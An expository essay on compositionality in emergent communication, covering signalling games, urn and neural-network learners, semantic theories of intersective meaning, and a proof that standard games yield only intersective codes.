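# Compositionality in emergent communication: why most models produce only its simplest form

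## Signalling games and the principle of compositionality

Emergent communication is the study of how agents that start without a shared language develop one. Most of the work uses simulations, in which researchers give two or more learners a task that requires one to tell another something, provide symbols that have no meaning yet, and examine the code the learners settle on. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviews 181 publications from the computer-science side of the field alone. Early researchers mostly tried to explain how human language formed, while later ones aimed to give artificial agents a language they can use. Both groups have most often tried to explain compositionality, which is roughly the property that lets someone who knows "blue" and "circle" understand "blue circle" without further instruction.

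### The game and its learners

Most of these simulations descend from a game that the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. A sender sees the situation but can only send a message. A receiver sees only the message and chooses an act. Each situation has one act that fits it, and both players earn a reward when the receiver picks that act. Nothing else ties messages to situations, so a message gets its meaning only from how the two players come to use it.

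The smallest version has two situations, two signals and two acts. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) describes its two perfect solutions: the first signal goes with the first situation and the second with the second, or the other way round. There are also bad solutions. For example, if the sender sends the same signal in every situation, the receiver may as well ignore it, and then neither player gains by changing strategy alone.

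Lewis assumed rational players who share common knowledge of their situation. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* recounts how the philosopher Brian Skyrms dropped that assumption and replaced it with natural selection or very simple learning.

The usual picture of such learning uses urns. Take four objects: a blue circle, a blue square, a red circle and a red square. The sender keeps one urn for each object, and each urn starts with one ball for each of four messages. The receiver keeps one urn for each message, with one ball for each object. When the blue circle turns up, the sender draws a ball from the blue-circle urn and sends the message on it. The receiver draws from the urn for that message and names the object on the ball. If the guess is right, each player returns the ball along with another of the same kind; if it is wrong, they only return the balls. The probability of a choice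 is therefore proportional to the reward it has accumulated:

P(m | s) = R(m | s) / Σ R(m′ | s)

R(m | s) is the number of balls for message m in the urn for object s, and the sum runs over all the messages. The receiver uses the same rule to choose acts given messages. For the blue circle, each message starts with a probability of 1/4. If a message succeeds, its probability rises to 2/5, and a second success raises it to 3/6.

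Urn learning is very crude, but it works better than one might expect. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that in the smallest game the urns approach optimal coordination in the long run, even though bad equilibria exist. This guarantee does not extend to games with more situations. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) that the expected payoff still converges in these games, but the resulting code can be a poor one, in which one message covers two situations while another situation has two messages. With the four objects, the players could use a single message for both blue ones and two synonyms for the red circle. They would then succeed in three rounds out of four and might never improve.

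Around 2016 computer scientists began to replace the urns with neural networks. In the game from *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language* (Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni, 2016), both players see the same two photographs, each showing an instance of a different concept from a set of 463 everyday ones (cat, apple, car). Only the sender knows which photograph is the target. It sends one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100, and the receiver, which sees the photographs in random order, points to one of them. Both networks receive a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, and this is their only supervision. A learning rule called REINFORCE then adjusts the networks' weights so that rewarded choices become more probable. Adding a ball to an urn has a similar effect, but it changes only what happens in that urn, while a change of weights alters how the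 network treats many pictures at once.

After 50,000 training games, the networks succeeded 99 or 100 per cent of the time in every configuration of this basic game. One of the two sender designs used only two symbols, even when a hundred were available, which is enough to tell two pictures apart. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020), a survey of this work, concludes that agents develop a code sufficient for the task, and that "hoping that such code will possess further desirable characteristics is wishful thinking."

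A one-symbol message has no parts, so compositionality becomes a question only when senders can combine symbols, as they can in later games. *Co-evolution of language and agents in referential games* (2020) uses a typical referential game, in which a sender network receives an image and produces a sequence of symbols up to a maximum length, and a receiver network has to find that image among several distractors. In a reconstruction game, the receiver gets no candidates and must describe the object instead. *Communication between Frozen Large Language Models via Prompt Optimization* (2026) treats the two as ends of one spectrum, since a referential game whose candidates include every possible object is in effect a reconstruction game. The sequences sometimes acquire visible structure. Lazaridou and Baroni cite a code in which the "word" for pizza was 5261 2250 5211, where the first number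 corresponded to food, the second to baked food and the third to pizzas.

The newest players in signalling games are large language models. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two copies of one model play 200 rounds about eight objects, each red or blue, circle or square, and small or large. The models' weights stay fixed, but the record of past play in the prompt changes from round to round. This memory replaces the urns and weight updates used in other studies.

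### The principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) defines the principle of compositionality as the claim that the structure of a complex expression and the meanings of its constituents determine the expression's meaning. The principle includes structure because "The rug is under the chair" and "The chair is under the rug" contain the same words but mean different things.

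The logician Richard Montague gave the principle its standard mathematical form in 1970. On his account, a language is compositional if there is a homomorphism from its expressions to their meanings. *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) defines a homomorphism as a map between two structures of the same type that preserves their operations. The logarithm is an example, because taking the logarithm of the product of two numbers gives the same result as adding their logarithms. Under Montague's condition, combining words and then finding the meaning of the phrase must give the same result as finding the meanings of the words and then combining those.

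Andreas (2019), in *Measuring Compositionality in Representation Learning*, carried the condition over to the messages of artificial agents, and it now usually appears in a form like this:

f((a, b)) = f(a) ∘ f(b)

The pair (a, b) is a situation with two parts, say the colour blue and the shape circle. The function f assigns a representation to each part and to the whole, and ∘ is some operation that combines representations. The code is compositional if the same f and ∘ satisfy the equation for every pair.

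"Representation" is deliberately vague here. It can be the message itself, in which case ∘ is concatenation. It can also be what the message means, which we can think of as a set of things. In that case ∘ is the composition function, which maps the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole. Most of the interesting questions are about this second reading.

The mapping also changes direction, since Montague's runs from expressions to meanings and the agents' code runs from situations to messages. The difference seems to matter little in a small game where every object has its own message, because one can read the code either way. But Rorot and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2023) argue in *Understanding “Compositionality” in Research on Language Emergence* that the definition of compositionality has changed in a series of apparently minor steps since the concept left the philosophy of language,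 and this looks like an example.

### Two codes for four objects

Now suppose that a message about the four objects consists of two signals, the first either *a* or *b* and the second either *c* or *d*. (These letters are unrelated to the a and b in the formula.) The table gives two codes that the players might reach.

| Object | First code | Second code |
|---|---|---|
| blue circle | *ac* | *ac* |
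| blue square | *ad* | *ad* |
| red circle | *bc* | *bd* |
| red square | *bd* | *bc* |

In the first code, *a* means blue, *b* means red, *c* means circle and *d* means square. The second code is the same except that the messages for the two red objects are swapped. Both codes give each object its own message, so a receiver who has learned either one never makes a mistake, and the players' reward is the same with either code.

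If ∘ is concatenation, only the first code satisfies the formula. In the second code, the message *ac* for the blue circle requires that f(blue) be *a* and f(circle) be *c*, but the message *bd* for the red circle requires that f(circle) be *d*. The first signal still indicates the colour, but the second indicates the shape only to someone who already knows the colour, because *c* is used for both blue circles and red squares, a category for which English has no word.

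There are 24 ways to assign these four messages to the four objects. In eight of them, each attribute has its own position, as in the first code. In the other sixteen, one position gives colour or shape and the other gives the mixture that *c* and *d* give in the second code. The urns described above hold whole messages, so the learning process treats *ac* as no more closely related to *ad*, which shares a symbol with it, than to *bd*, which shares none. By symmetry, all 24 codes are equally likely, so players who reach a perfect code this way reach one of the first eight only a third of the time.

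When more signals are available, a code can lose even the partial structure of the second column. In a holistic code, messages have meaning only as wholes. Korbak, Zubek and Rączaszek-Leonardi (2020), in *Measuring non-trivial compositionality in emergent communication*, built one by assigning each object a different random pair of letters. In their sample, the blue square was *ia*, the blue circle *hj* and the blue ellipse *ea*. Their compositional code for the same objects has *hf*, *hi* and *hd*, with *h* for blue. Agents can do well without any such regularity. In one condition that Talebirad and colleagues tested, the language models could consult a public table of which messages had worked before. They reached 83 per cent accuracy in the last fifty rounds, compared with 25 per cent by chance, but they were using a lookup table, and on average the messages for similar objects were no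 more alike than the messages for dissimilar ones.

### Why researchers want to explain it

Even if a holistic code wins the game just as well, there are reasons to care about compositional codes. The oldest is that people understand sentences they have never met before. Gottlob Frege, writing around 1914, thought this was possible only because we construct the sense of a sentence from parts that correspond to words. Philosophers now call this the argument from productivity. A related argument starts from the observation that anyone who can understand "black dog" and "white cat" can presumably also understand "white dog" and "black cat".

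Neither argument is conclusive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an estimate that English has around twenty-five thousand idioms, and people don't work out the meaning of an idiom from its words. The encyclopedia also offers chess notation as a system that people use productively although it may not be compositional. "Bb5" means that a bishop moves to the square b5, but the reader has to know from the earlier moves which bishop it is and where it comes from. It still seems hard to deny the more modest claim that natural languages are mostly compositional and that this explains much of our ability to understand new sentences.

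Learning gives another reason for codes to be compositional, and simulations can use it directly. Korbak and colleagues combined 25 colours and 25 shapes to make 625 objects. A learner of a compositional code could in principle master all 625 messages from 25 well-chosen examples that together include every colour and every shape, whereas a learner of a holistic code who had seen the same 25 would know nothing about the other 600. Like the first learner, children have to learn their language from a sample of it. Iterated learning applies this idea by having each generation of learners pick up the code from part of the previous generation's output. Simon Kirby and colleagues argued in 2015 that compositional structure develops only if the code has to be both easy to learn and able to distinguish different things.

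Communication is widespread in nature, but LaCroix (2019), in *Biology and Compositionality*, found that compositional signals are extremely rare or absent there, with most of the suggestive data coming from a few species of African forest monkey. Compositionality therefore seemed to be what separates language from mere signalling, and explaining it seemed a manageable part of the much bigger problem of explaining language. LaCroix draws the opposite conclusion from the rarity and thinks researchers have picked the wrong target. The contrast between language and animal communication has become less clear since 2019. *Extensive compositionality in the vocal system of bonobos* (Berthet, Surbeck and Townsend, 2025) reports that every type of call made by wild bonobos occurs in at least one compositional combination. Nobody yet knows whether bonobos are unusual in this respect.

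Computer scientists have their own interest in compositionality because they want agents to handle combinations they never saw in training and to use codes that people can learn to read. A simulation in which agents arrive at something like the first column of the table therefore counts as a success for several reasons, and researchers have produced many such simulations.

Korbak and colleagues think these successes are more limited than they seem. They say the vast majority of computational models explain the emergence of "only a very basic form of compositionality", in which a complex message applies to exactly the things that all its parts apply to. "Blue circle" is an example, since it applies to whatever is both blue and a circle. "Biggest apple" works differently, because the biggest apple in the kitchen is seldom one of the biggest things in the kitchen. The formula f((a, b)) = f(a)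 ∘ f(b) allows both kinds of phrase because it doesn't restrict ∘, and natural languages are full of the second kind. This raises the questions of whether Korbak and colleagues are right about the models and, if so, which features of the games explain the limitation.

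## Meanings that intersect and meanings that do not

A communication system is trivially compositional, according to the linguist Steinert-Threlkeld, in *Towards the Emergence of Non-trivial Compositionality*, if the meaning of a complex expression is always the intersection of the meanings of its parts. "Intersective" is a more descriptive name for the same property. If we write ⟦blue⟧ for the set of things to which "blue" applies, then

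⟦blue circle⟧ = ⟦blue⟧ ∩ ⟦circle⟧

Of the four objects in the signalling game, only the blue circle is in both sets. Composition by any other rule is non-intersective.

This definition would be empty if a word could have a different meaning in every phrase. Skilful cooks are all cooks, so we could always get them by intersecting the cooks with the set of skilful cooks, and then call that second set the meaning of "skilful". Partee (2007), in *Compositionality and coercion in semantics*, rules this out by requiring a single property that works with every noun. On her definition, an adjective A is intersective if there is a property P such that, for every noun N and every x,

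x is an A N if and only if x is P and x is N.

In the definition, P comes before "every noun", so P must be the same for every phrase. Partee's example is "carnivorous", since a carnivorous mammal is something that is both carnivorous and a mammal.

A simple inference tests whether an adjective is intersective. Schwarzschild (2025), in *Pure Event Semantics*, gives the example of someone holding an edible flower that is also a gift, who must therefore be holding an edible gift. With an intersective adjective this inference can't fail, because the flower is both an edible thing and a gift, and anything that is both is an edible gift.

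### Where intersection fails

"Skilful" fails the test. In Steinert-Threlkeld's example, Jakub is a skilful rock climber and also a cook, but it doesn't follow that he is a skilful cook. The noun contributes an activity as well as a set of people, and "skilful" picks out the people who are good at that activity. Partee calls such adjectives subsective because the skilful cooks are always a subset of the cooks, even though we can't find them by intersecting the cooks with a fixed set of skilful people.

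A function that takes only sets of people as input can't capture the meaning of "skilful", however complex it is. Suppose that a village's only two climbers, Jakub and Ana, are also its only cooks, and that Jakub is the only skilful climber and Ana the only skilful cook. "Climber" and "cook" then apply to the same set of people, so the function would have to give the same answer for "skilful climber" and "skilful cook". Semanticists call "skilful" intensional because it operates on the property of being a cook, not just on the set of cooks. Montague therefore treated adjectives in general as functions from properties to properties. Korbak and colleagues define non-trivial compositionality as composition by a more complex function over sets of objects, so strictly speaking their own example of "good cook" doesn't fit their definition.

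"Biggest apple" fails to be an intersection for a different reason. In a kitchen with three apples, 6, 7 and 8 centimetres across, and a melon of 20 centimetres, "biggest apple" applies to the 8-centimetre apple and "biggest fruit" to the melon. If "biggest" stood for one set, that set would have to contain both, and both would then count as the biggest fruit. In Steinert-Threlkeld's analysis, an adjective such as "big" contributes a scale, which assigns each object a size. The ending "-est" contributes no set of its own. It takes the scale and a set of objects supplied by the context, and returns the object in that set that ranks highest. Here the noun matters only through the things it applies to, so if the apples were the only green things in the kitchen, the biggest apple would also be the biggest green thing.

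No set can be the meaning of "not" in "not a circle". Intersecting ⟦circle⟧ with another set can only remove members, so everything in ⟦not⟧ ∩ ⟦circle⟧ would have to be a circle, but "not a circle" applies to the two squares. "Not" instead maps a set to its complement, which is everything outside the set. Korbak and colleagues built a small code around this case, in which the agent has a word *x* for boxes but none for circles, and calls a circle *!x*. They point out that no set could be the meaning of *!*. A colour symbol goes in front and combines with the shape by intersection, so *a!x* is a blue circle. But one sign like *!* makes the whole code non-intersective, because the definition requires every combination to be an intersection.

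"Fake gun" seems to contain a hidden negation. On the traditional classification that Partee reviews, "fake" is privative, meaning that no fake N is an N, so the proof for "not" carries over. Partee argues against this classification. People ask "Is that gun real or fake?", which would be a strange question if "gun" already excluded fakes. She thinks hearers stretch the noun to cover imitations, and that fake guns are a subset of guns in this wider sense. Guerrini (2024), in *Keeping Fake Simple*, defends the negation analysis, defining a fake P as something that is intended to resemble a P but is not a P. He argues that this definition gives correct predictions when "fake" applies twice, where other theories fail.

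Intersection fails whichever view is right. Even if "Rolex" covers imitations, "fake" fails the substitution test, because a fake Rolex that works is a watch but not a fake watch.

Quantifiers don't apply to objects at all. Nothing in the world is a "most". Pietroski, in *Quantification and Second-Order Monadicity*, describes the usual treatment, which goes back to Frege and takes a quantifier to express a relation between two sets. For a sentence of the form "… A are B", the relations are:

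- some: A ∩ B is not empty
- every: A is included in B
- most: A ∩ B has more members than the part of A outside B

Let A be the circles among the four objects and B the blue things. Then "some circle is blue" is true, while "every circle is blue" and "most circles are blue" are false. The two sets are the same in all three sentences, so the difference must come from the quantifier, which specifies how to compare them. Two of the three definitions use intersection, but only as a step in the comparison.

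Word order is a simpler problem for intersection, because A ∩ B and B ∩ A are the same set. "Brutus stabbed Caesar" and "Caesar stabbed Brutus" contain the same words, so pure intersection would give them the same meaning, even though the order shows who did the stabbing.

Order doesn't always have this effect. Korbak and colleagues include an order-sensitive code among their non-trivial ones. The letter *d* means blue in first position and square in second position, so *dd* means a blue square. Order matters only because the code has homonyms. If we count *d* in first position and *d* in second position as two signals, as Steinert-Threlkeld's formal treatment does, *dd* applies to whatever is both blue and square, so the composition is intersective.

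### The argument from function words

Steinert-Threlkeld opens with Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky", in which the nouns, verbs and adjectives are mostly nonsense but words like "and", "the" and "did" are ordinary English. We can follow the structure of "the slithy toves did gyre and gimble in the wabe" without knowing what a tove is. Linguists call the nouns, verbs and adjectives content words and the others function words, and every natural language has both. Languages gain new nouns easily, but adding a new determiner (a word such as "the" or "every") is very hard.

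From this division Steinert-Threlkeld argues that natural languages can't be purely intersective:

1. Function words contribute no independent content to a sentence. They give structure to the content that other words contribute.
2. If composition is always intersective, every part of a complex expression contributes its meaning independently of the other parts.
3. So a purely intersective language has no function words, and any language that has them must compose some of its expressions in another way.

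The conclusion follows from the premises. The second premise nearly restates the definition, but it has a small gap. A purely intersective language could contain a word that applies to everything, because such a word would leave any intersection unchanged. The "and" in "blue and round" may be one. The argument therefore works best for function words that change what a message applies to, such as "not" and "most".

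I would expect more resistance to the first premise.

 Steinert-Threlkeld counts tenses among the function words, yet the past tense seems to contribute something of its own, namely that the event is over.

The converse is false, as Steinert-Threlkeld also points out, because a language can have non-intersective composition without function words. Suppose a language's only complex expressions consist of an adjective and a noun, and all its adjectives work like "skilful". Its composition is non-intersective, but "skilful" is a content word, and the language has no function words. A simulation in which agents invented this language would have got beyond intersection without explaining where grammar comes from.

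### The case for intersection

Textbooks usually treat intersection as one rule among several. The draft of *Invitation to formal semantics* (2025) lists the intersective rule, standardly called Predicate Modification, alongside Function Application, in which the meaning of one part is a function that takes the meaning of the other as its input. Function Application can handle all the hard cases above. But some semanticists think intersection can do far more than those cases suggest, if we choose carefully what to intersect.

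The simplest way to treat an apparently non-intersective adjective as intersective is to add a hidden comparison class. "Tall" seems to fail the substitution test, because a tall jockey who also plays basketball needn't be a tall basketball player. Partee reports Hans Kamp's 1975 reply that "tall" is intersective but depends on context. The standard of height changes between the premise and the conclusion, and the inference is valid if we hold that standard fixed.

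Pietroski, in *Describing I-junction*, builds the comparison into the phrase itself. Applied to "big ant", his proposal is that the phrase applies to x if there are some things, the Xs, such that

BIG-ONE(x, X) & ANT(X)

In words, x is a big one of the Xs, and the Xs are ants. The Xs presumably have to be all the relevant ants, since almost any ant is big compared with some others. Pietroski suggests that even "brown cow" may work like this, because a brown cow is brown for a cow.

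A comparison class also explains one of the two steps in interpreting "biggest apple". Once the context supplies the apples as the class, "biggest" applies only to the 8-centimetre apple, and intersecting that with the set of apples still picks out the same apple. The comparison class doesn't explain how "big" combines with "-est", the step that Steinert-Threlkeld's analysis treats as non-intersective.

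A comparison class is not enough to interpret adjectives like "talented" and "skilful", although Pietroski mentions "talented musician" alongside "big ant". In the village where the climbers and the cooks are the same two people, both nouns supply the same comparison class, yet the skilful climber is not the skilful cook. Partee therefore separates the two cases, treating "large" as dependent on context and "skilful" as intensional.

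Schwarzschild has a better answer for "skilful", in which nouns apply to states instead of individuals. Jakub is one person, but his climber state and his cook state are two different states. If "skilful" also applies to states, then "skilful climber" is the intersection of the skilful states and the climber states. The premises imply that Jakub's climber state is skilful but nothing about his cook state, so the bad inference fails, as it should. This analysis also solves the problem of the village.

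On this view, intersection fails even in the easy cases. Being edible is not the same as being a flower, so no state is both an edible state and a flower state, and the two sets have no members in common. Schwarzschild therefore analyses "edible flower" as a flower state that shares its participant with an edible state. "Blue circle" would need the same extra relation, while "skilful cook" would not. Whether a phrase is intersective thus depends partly on what we take its words to apply to.

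Schwarzschild thinks a function, rather than intersection, may be the right analysis for some of these adjectives, such as "molecular" in "molecular biologist", since nobody would say the biologist is molecular. An adjective can also belong to both classes. He cites the French *bon chef*, a chef who is good at cooking, and *chef bon*, which can mean a chef who is a good person. Reichard, in *Inference and Grammar*, argues that most adjectives systematically have both kinds of reading, which suggests that the difference doesn't lie in the individual words.

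Pietroski's own position, which he calls Conjunctivism, is much more ambitious. His book *Events and Semantic Architecture* argues that in human languages, putting two expressions together always signifies the conjunction of predicates. The view treats sentences as descriptions of events. "Fido chased Garfield yesterday" then means roughly that some event meets four conditions: its agent was Fido, it was a chase, its theme (the thing acted on) was Garfield, and it occurred yesterday. Each condition picks out a set of events, and the sentence is true if some event is in all four sets.

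The same method gives an answer to the problem of word order. "Brutus stabbed Caesar" becomes

∃e [AGENT(e, Brutus) & STAB(e) & PATIENT(e, Caesar) & PAST(e)]

where ∃e means "there is an event e such that". Exchanging the names produces different conditions, so the two sentences differ in meaning even though the order of the conditions is irrelevant. Tense is simply one more condition on the event. If that is right, the first premise of the function-word argument is false for tense, which contributes content in the same way as a verb.

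The best argument for Conjunctivism is that it would explain why some meanings never occur. Logic allows a phrase that means "x is brown and y is a cow", but "brown cow" can't mean this, and Pietroski thinks a very restricted kind of conjunction would explain why. Pietroski (2008) adds in *Minimalist Meaning, Internalist Interpretation* that languages seem to avoid words that take many arguments. We say "Bob is between Al and Carl" because English has no verb "to between" that takes all three names directly. But a phrase can have any number of modifiers. We would expect this difference if conjunction were the basic operation and arguments were the special case.

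Even quantifiers can take this form. In *Quantification and Second-Order Monadicity*, Pietroski applies them to pairs of an object and a truth value, *t* or *f*. "Most circles are blue" is true if there are some pairs that meet three conditions: most of them have *t*, their objects are exactly the circles, and each has *t* if and only if its object is blue. With the four objects, the pairs that meet the last two conditions are the blue circle with *t* and the red circle with *f*. Only one of the two has *t*, so the sentence is false. For "every" or "no", only the first condition changes.

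So conjunction can account for word order and quantifiers, and with Schwarzschild's states it can also account for "skilful". It is less clear whether it can account for negation. Pietroski says his other work covers it, but the proof about "not a circle" still holds for sets of objects, so any conjunctive account of negation has to intersect something other than sets of objects, as his account of quantifiers does. "Fake" raises the same problem if Guerrini is right that it contains a negation.

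This account has to explain much of a sentence's meaning by something other than conjunction. "Caesar" has to become "has Caesar as its patient" before it can join the conjunction, and that step isn't an intersection. Pietroski attributes the step to the grammatical relation between the verb and its argument. He concedes in *Language and Conceptual Reanalysis* that many phrasal concepts are "not merely conjunctive", since "chase cows" doesn't apply to things that are both chases and cows. "Most" still involves a comparison of numbers, but that comparison is now part of the word's meaning.

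Pietroski's view changes the description of the gap between emergent communication and human language more than the size of that gap. Simulated agents that name a blue circle with one signal for the colour and one for the shape are intersecting sets of objects. They have no events with agents and patients to intersect, and no pairs of objects and truth values. If Pietroski is right, researchers need to explain how simulated agents acquire these richer things to intersect and the grammatical relations that introduce them, but not how they acquire a second rule of composition.

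### Compositional, intersective and naively compositional

Researchers often conflate three properties of codes. The weakest is compositionality, which requires only that some fixed rule of combination satisfies Montague's condition. Intersectivity is stricter, because the rule that combines the signals' meanings must be intersection. The strictest is naive compositionality, a term from Eugene Kharitonov and Marco Baroni, which requires each signal to stand for exactly one value of one attribute.

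In a game about objects with attributes, a naively compositional code is also intersective, but an intersective code needn't be naive. In the second code for the four objects, for example, *b* means red and *d* applies to blue squares and red circles. Only the red circle is in both sets, and its message is *bd*. The composition is therefore intersective, although *d* doesn't stand for any colour or shape.

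Korbak and colleagues treat the two stricter properties as essentially the same, and this affects their list of non-trivial codes. One of them is an entangled code, in which every signal depends on both attributes. For a small version, number five colours and five shapes from 0 to 4, and let the arithmetic wrap around, so that 4 + 1 is 0. The two signals are

first signal = colour − shape
second signal = colour + shape

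An object with colour 3 and shape 1 gets the message 2 4. The first signal, 2, applies to five objects, whose colour and shape are (2, 0), (3, 1), (4, 2), (0, 3) and (1, 4). The second signal, 4, also applies to five objects, but the object with colour 3 and shape 1 is the only one to which both signals apply.

This code is compositional, because a sender can build each message by a fixed rule, adding the pair of numbers for the colour to the pair for the shape. For example, (3, 3) + (−1, 1) = (2, 4). The code is also intersective, but it is not naive. The negation code, which uses *!x* for circles, differs in the respect that matters for function words. It is not intersective, because no set of objects can serve as the meaning of *!*.

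## Why standard signalling games produce only intersective codes

Steinert-Threlkeld examined three well-known models of how agents come to combine signals and found only intersection in each. The models share three assumptions, and he proved that in any game with those assumptions, players who communicate perfectly have an intersective code.

### The three models

The oldest of the models, by Martin Nowak and David Krakauer (1999), treats each event as an object paired with an action. Stumpf illustrates it in *Language's place in nature* with lions and zebras that run or sleep. One kind of language has a separate word for each event, so the words for a sleeping lion and a sleeping zebra have nothing in common. The other kind has nouns for the animals and verbs for the actions, and speakers send one of each. This brings no advantage with only four events, because speakers need four words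 either way, and those who use nouns and verbs must also remember which words are nouns. It can help once events outnumber the nouns and verbs combined. With five animals and five actions, for instance, ten words are enough to describe all twenty-five events.

*Information and Meaning in the Evolution of Compositional Signals* (LaCroix, 2025) describes Nowak and Krakauer's model of which of the two kinds of language natural selection favours. Each individual uses single words with probability *p* and noun-verb combinations with probability 1 − *p*. Individuals talk to everyone else in the population, and those who communicate better have more offspring. Only *p* = 0 and *p* = 1 are evolutionarily stable, meaning that a population at either value resists invasion by a few individuals with a different *p*. The population in the model evolves to use only the combinations.

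The noun-verb language is intersective by design. "Lion" applies to events that involve a lion, "sleeps" applies to events of sleeping, and "lion sleeps" applies to events in both sets. Since the modellers wrote both languages in advance, selection could only pick one of them. LaCroix therefore observes that the model shows whether combining words helps, but not how anyone would start combining them.

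In Jeffrey Barrett's game, the players have to find the combinations themselves. *Dynamic Partitioning and the Conventionality of Kinds* (Barrett 2007) describes a version with four situations and two senders. Both senders see the situation, and each sends 0 or 1 without knowing what the other has sent. The receiver knows who sent each signal and has to choose the one act out of four that fits the situation. One signal can distinguish only two situations, so the senders have to divide the work, but they have no way of agreeing how.

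The players learn with urns. Each sender has an urn for each situation, with balls marked 0 and 1, and the receiver has an urn for each of the four possible pairs of signals. Of 2,000 runs of a million plays each, 73 per cent passed Barrett's threshold for success, a correct act in more than 80 per cent of plays. The other runs got stuck at about three correct acts out of four. With a single sender choosing from four whole messages, 78 per cent of runs passed, so combining signals made the task only slightly harder. *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (Barrett, 2006), an earlier report on the same game, also reports runs of a hundred million plays, after which the successful players typically made fewer than one mistake in ten thousand.

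On a successful run, each sender divides the four situations into two pairs, and each of one sender's pairs shares exactly one situation with each of the other's. Steinert-Threlkeld pictures the situations as a two-by-two square in which one sender names the row and the other names the column. The receiver picks the situation at their intersection. Skyrms later reinterpreted the game as a single sender sending two signals in order, and the mathematics is the same.

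The code in *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017) looks much more like a language. Neural networks control agents that move around a flat world with coloured landmarks. Each agent has a private goal with three parts: an action (go to, look at or do nothing), a landmark, and the agent that should perform the action. For example, the red agent's goal may be for the blue agent to go to the red landmark, which the blue agent can't know unless the red agent communicates it. At every time step, an agent can send one of 20 symbols to everyone or stay silent. The agents don't share a coordinate system, so they can't just send a position.

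After training, the agents had separate symbols for the actions, for the colours of the landmarks and for one another. In a typical trial, the red agent sent three symbols that Mordatch and Abbeel label GOTO, RED and BLUE-AGENT. The language has no fixed word order, and another agent in the same trial put the symbol for the agent first and the symbol for the action last. Each symbol contributes its meaning independently, so the red agent's message applies to every goal whose action is going, whose landmark is red and whose agent is blue.

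These agents are therefore intersecting sets of goals. Each goal has an action and a participant, somewhat like the events in Pietroski's analysis of sentences. But the agents don't need grammar to show who does what. The symbol for the blue agent is unrelated to the symbol for a blue landmark, so each word already includes its role.

Mordatch and Abbeel give two reasons for the tidy vocabulary. They penalised rare symbols more than common ones, which discourages synonyms. They also trained the agents on many different set-ups at once. When a world contained only one landmark, the agents formed no word for it and communicated only the rest of the goal. In simple cases like this, the agents developed words for single concepts, which they then combined in harder cases. Steinert-Threlkeld's theorem doesn't depend on either feature.

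### The theorem and its proof

The three assumptions are:

- **A1.** The players communicate about a fixed set of situations.
- **A2.** Perfect communication means that the receiver always identifies the actual situation.
- **A3.** Every message is a sequence of the same length, and each position has a fixed set of signals.

Barrett's game clearly meets all three assumptions, but Mordatch and Abbeel's matches them less closely. Although its landmarks change from trial to trial, a colour identifies a landmark whichever others are present, so the agents can treat the possible goals as a fixed set. The agents earn most of their reward by reaching the right places, but Mordatch and Abbeel also reward them for predicting one another's goals, which is close to A2. Silence raises a question about the third assumption, since these agents don't have to send a symbol at every step.

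To state the theorem, let X be the set of situations. The sender is a function f that gives each situation a message, and the receiver is a function g that gives each message a situation. We write f(x)ᵢ for the signal that the sender puts in position i when the situation is x. Steinert-Threlkeld takes the meaning of a signal to be the set of situations in which the sender uses it in that position:

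⟦m⟧ᵢ = {x in X : f(x)ᵢ = m}

Communication is perfect if g(f(x)) = x for every situation x. According to the theorem, perfect communication implies that for every message m₁m₂…mₙ that the sender uses,

{g(m₁m₂…mₙ)} = ⟦m₁⟧₁ ∩ ⟦m₂⟧₂ ∩ … ∩ ⟦mₙ⟧ₙ

In words, the receiver's answer is the one situation that belongs to the meaning of every signal in the message. The proof takes four steps:

1. No two situations have the same message. If f(x) = f(y), then g(f(x)) = g(f(y)), and since communication is perfect, this means that x = y.
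2. Take any message that the sender uses, and let x be its situation. The sender uses each signal of the message, in its position, when the situation is x. So x belongs to every set in the intersection.
3. Suppose that some situation y also belongs to every set. Then f(y) has the same signal as f(x) in position 1, in position 2 and so on to the end. The messages have the same length, so they have no other signals in which they could differ, and f(y) = f(x).
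4. By step 1, y = x. The intersection therefore contains x and nothing else, and x is also the receiver's answer.

The theorem covers the less tidy of the two codes for coloured shapes, in which *ac* means the blue circle, *ad* the blue square, *bd* the red circle and *bc* the red square.

The proof assumes that the sender always uses the same message for the same situation. Steinert-Threlkeld thinks this assumption loses no generality, because players who communicate perfectly would have to choose deterministically. That is true of the receiver, but a sender with more messages than situations can choose randomly among synonyms. Suppose there are only two objects, a circle and a square, and messages consist of two signals, each *a* or *b*. The sender tosses a coin to choose between *aa* and *bb* for the circle, and between *ab* and *ba* for the square. A receiver who checks whether the two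 signals match will never make a mistake. But the sender uses each signal, in each position, for both objects, so every signal's meaning is the set of both objects, and intersecting these sets can't single out the circle.

Steinert-Threlkeld suggests that a version of the theorem for random senders would probably need conditional independence, meaning that once the situation is given, the choice of signal in one position has no effect on the choice in another. This condition is sufficient. If the choices are independent, a whole message is possible in any situation where each of its signals is possible. Under perfect communication, a message is possible in only one situation, so no other situation can allow all of its signals. Barrett's two senders meet the condition because neither knows what the other has sent. The sender with the coin does not, because it has to make the second signal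 match the first or differ from it.

The exception therefore applies only when a single sender controls the whole message, has spare messages, and chooses among them at random. Barrett's game has exactly as many messages as situations, so none are spare, and Mordatch and Abbeel's penalty discourages synonyms.

### How much depends on the definition of meaning

Steps 2 and 3 of the proof don't involve the receiver, so they hold for any sender that has one message per situation, however badly chosen. The set of situations in which such a sender uses a whole message is always the intersection of the sets in which it uses each of the message's signals, because sending *bd* consists of sending *b* first and *d* second. This is true even of a sender that sends *bd* in every situation, since *b*, *d* and *bd* then all apply to every situation. Perfect communication only ensures that the intersection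 has a single member.

The theorem therefore depends mostly on equating a signal's meaning with the set of situations in which the sender uses it. On that definition, even holistic codes are intersective. For example, a club might give each member a different three-digit number at random. Only member 472 has a number with 4 first, 7 second and 2 third, so the number identifies its owner by intersection. But the members whose numbers begin with 4 have nothing else in common, so the 4 doesn't describe them. The holistic code that Korbak and colleagues built from random pairs of letters is intersective in the same way.

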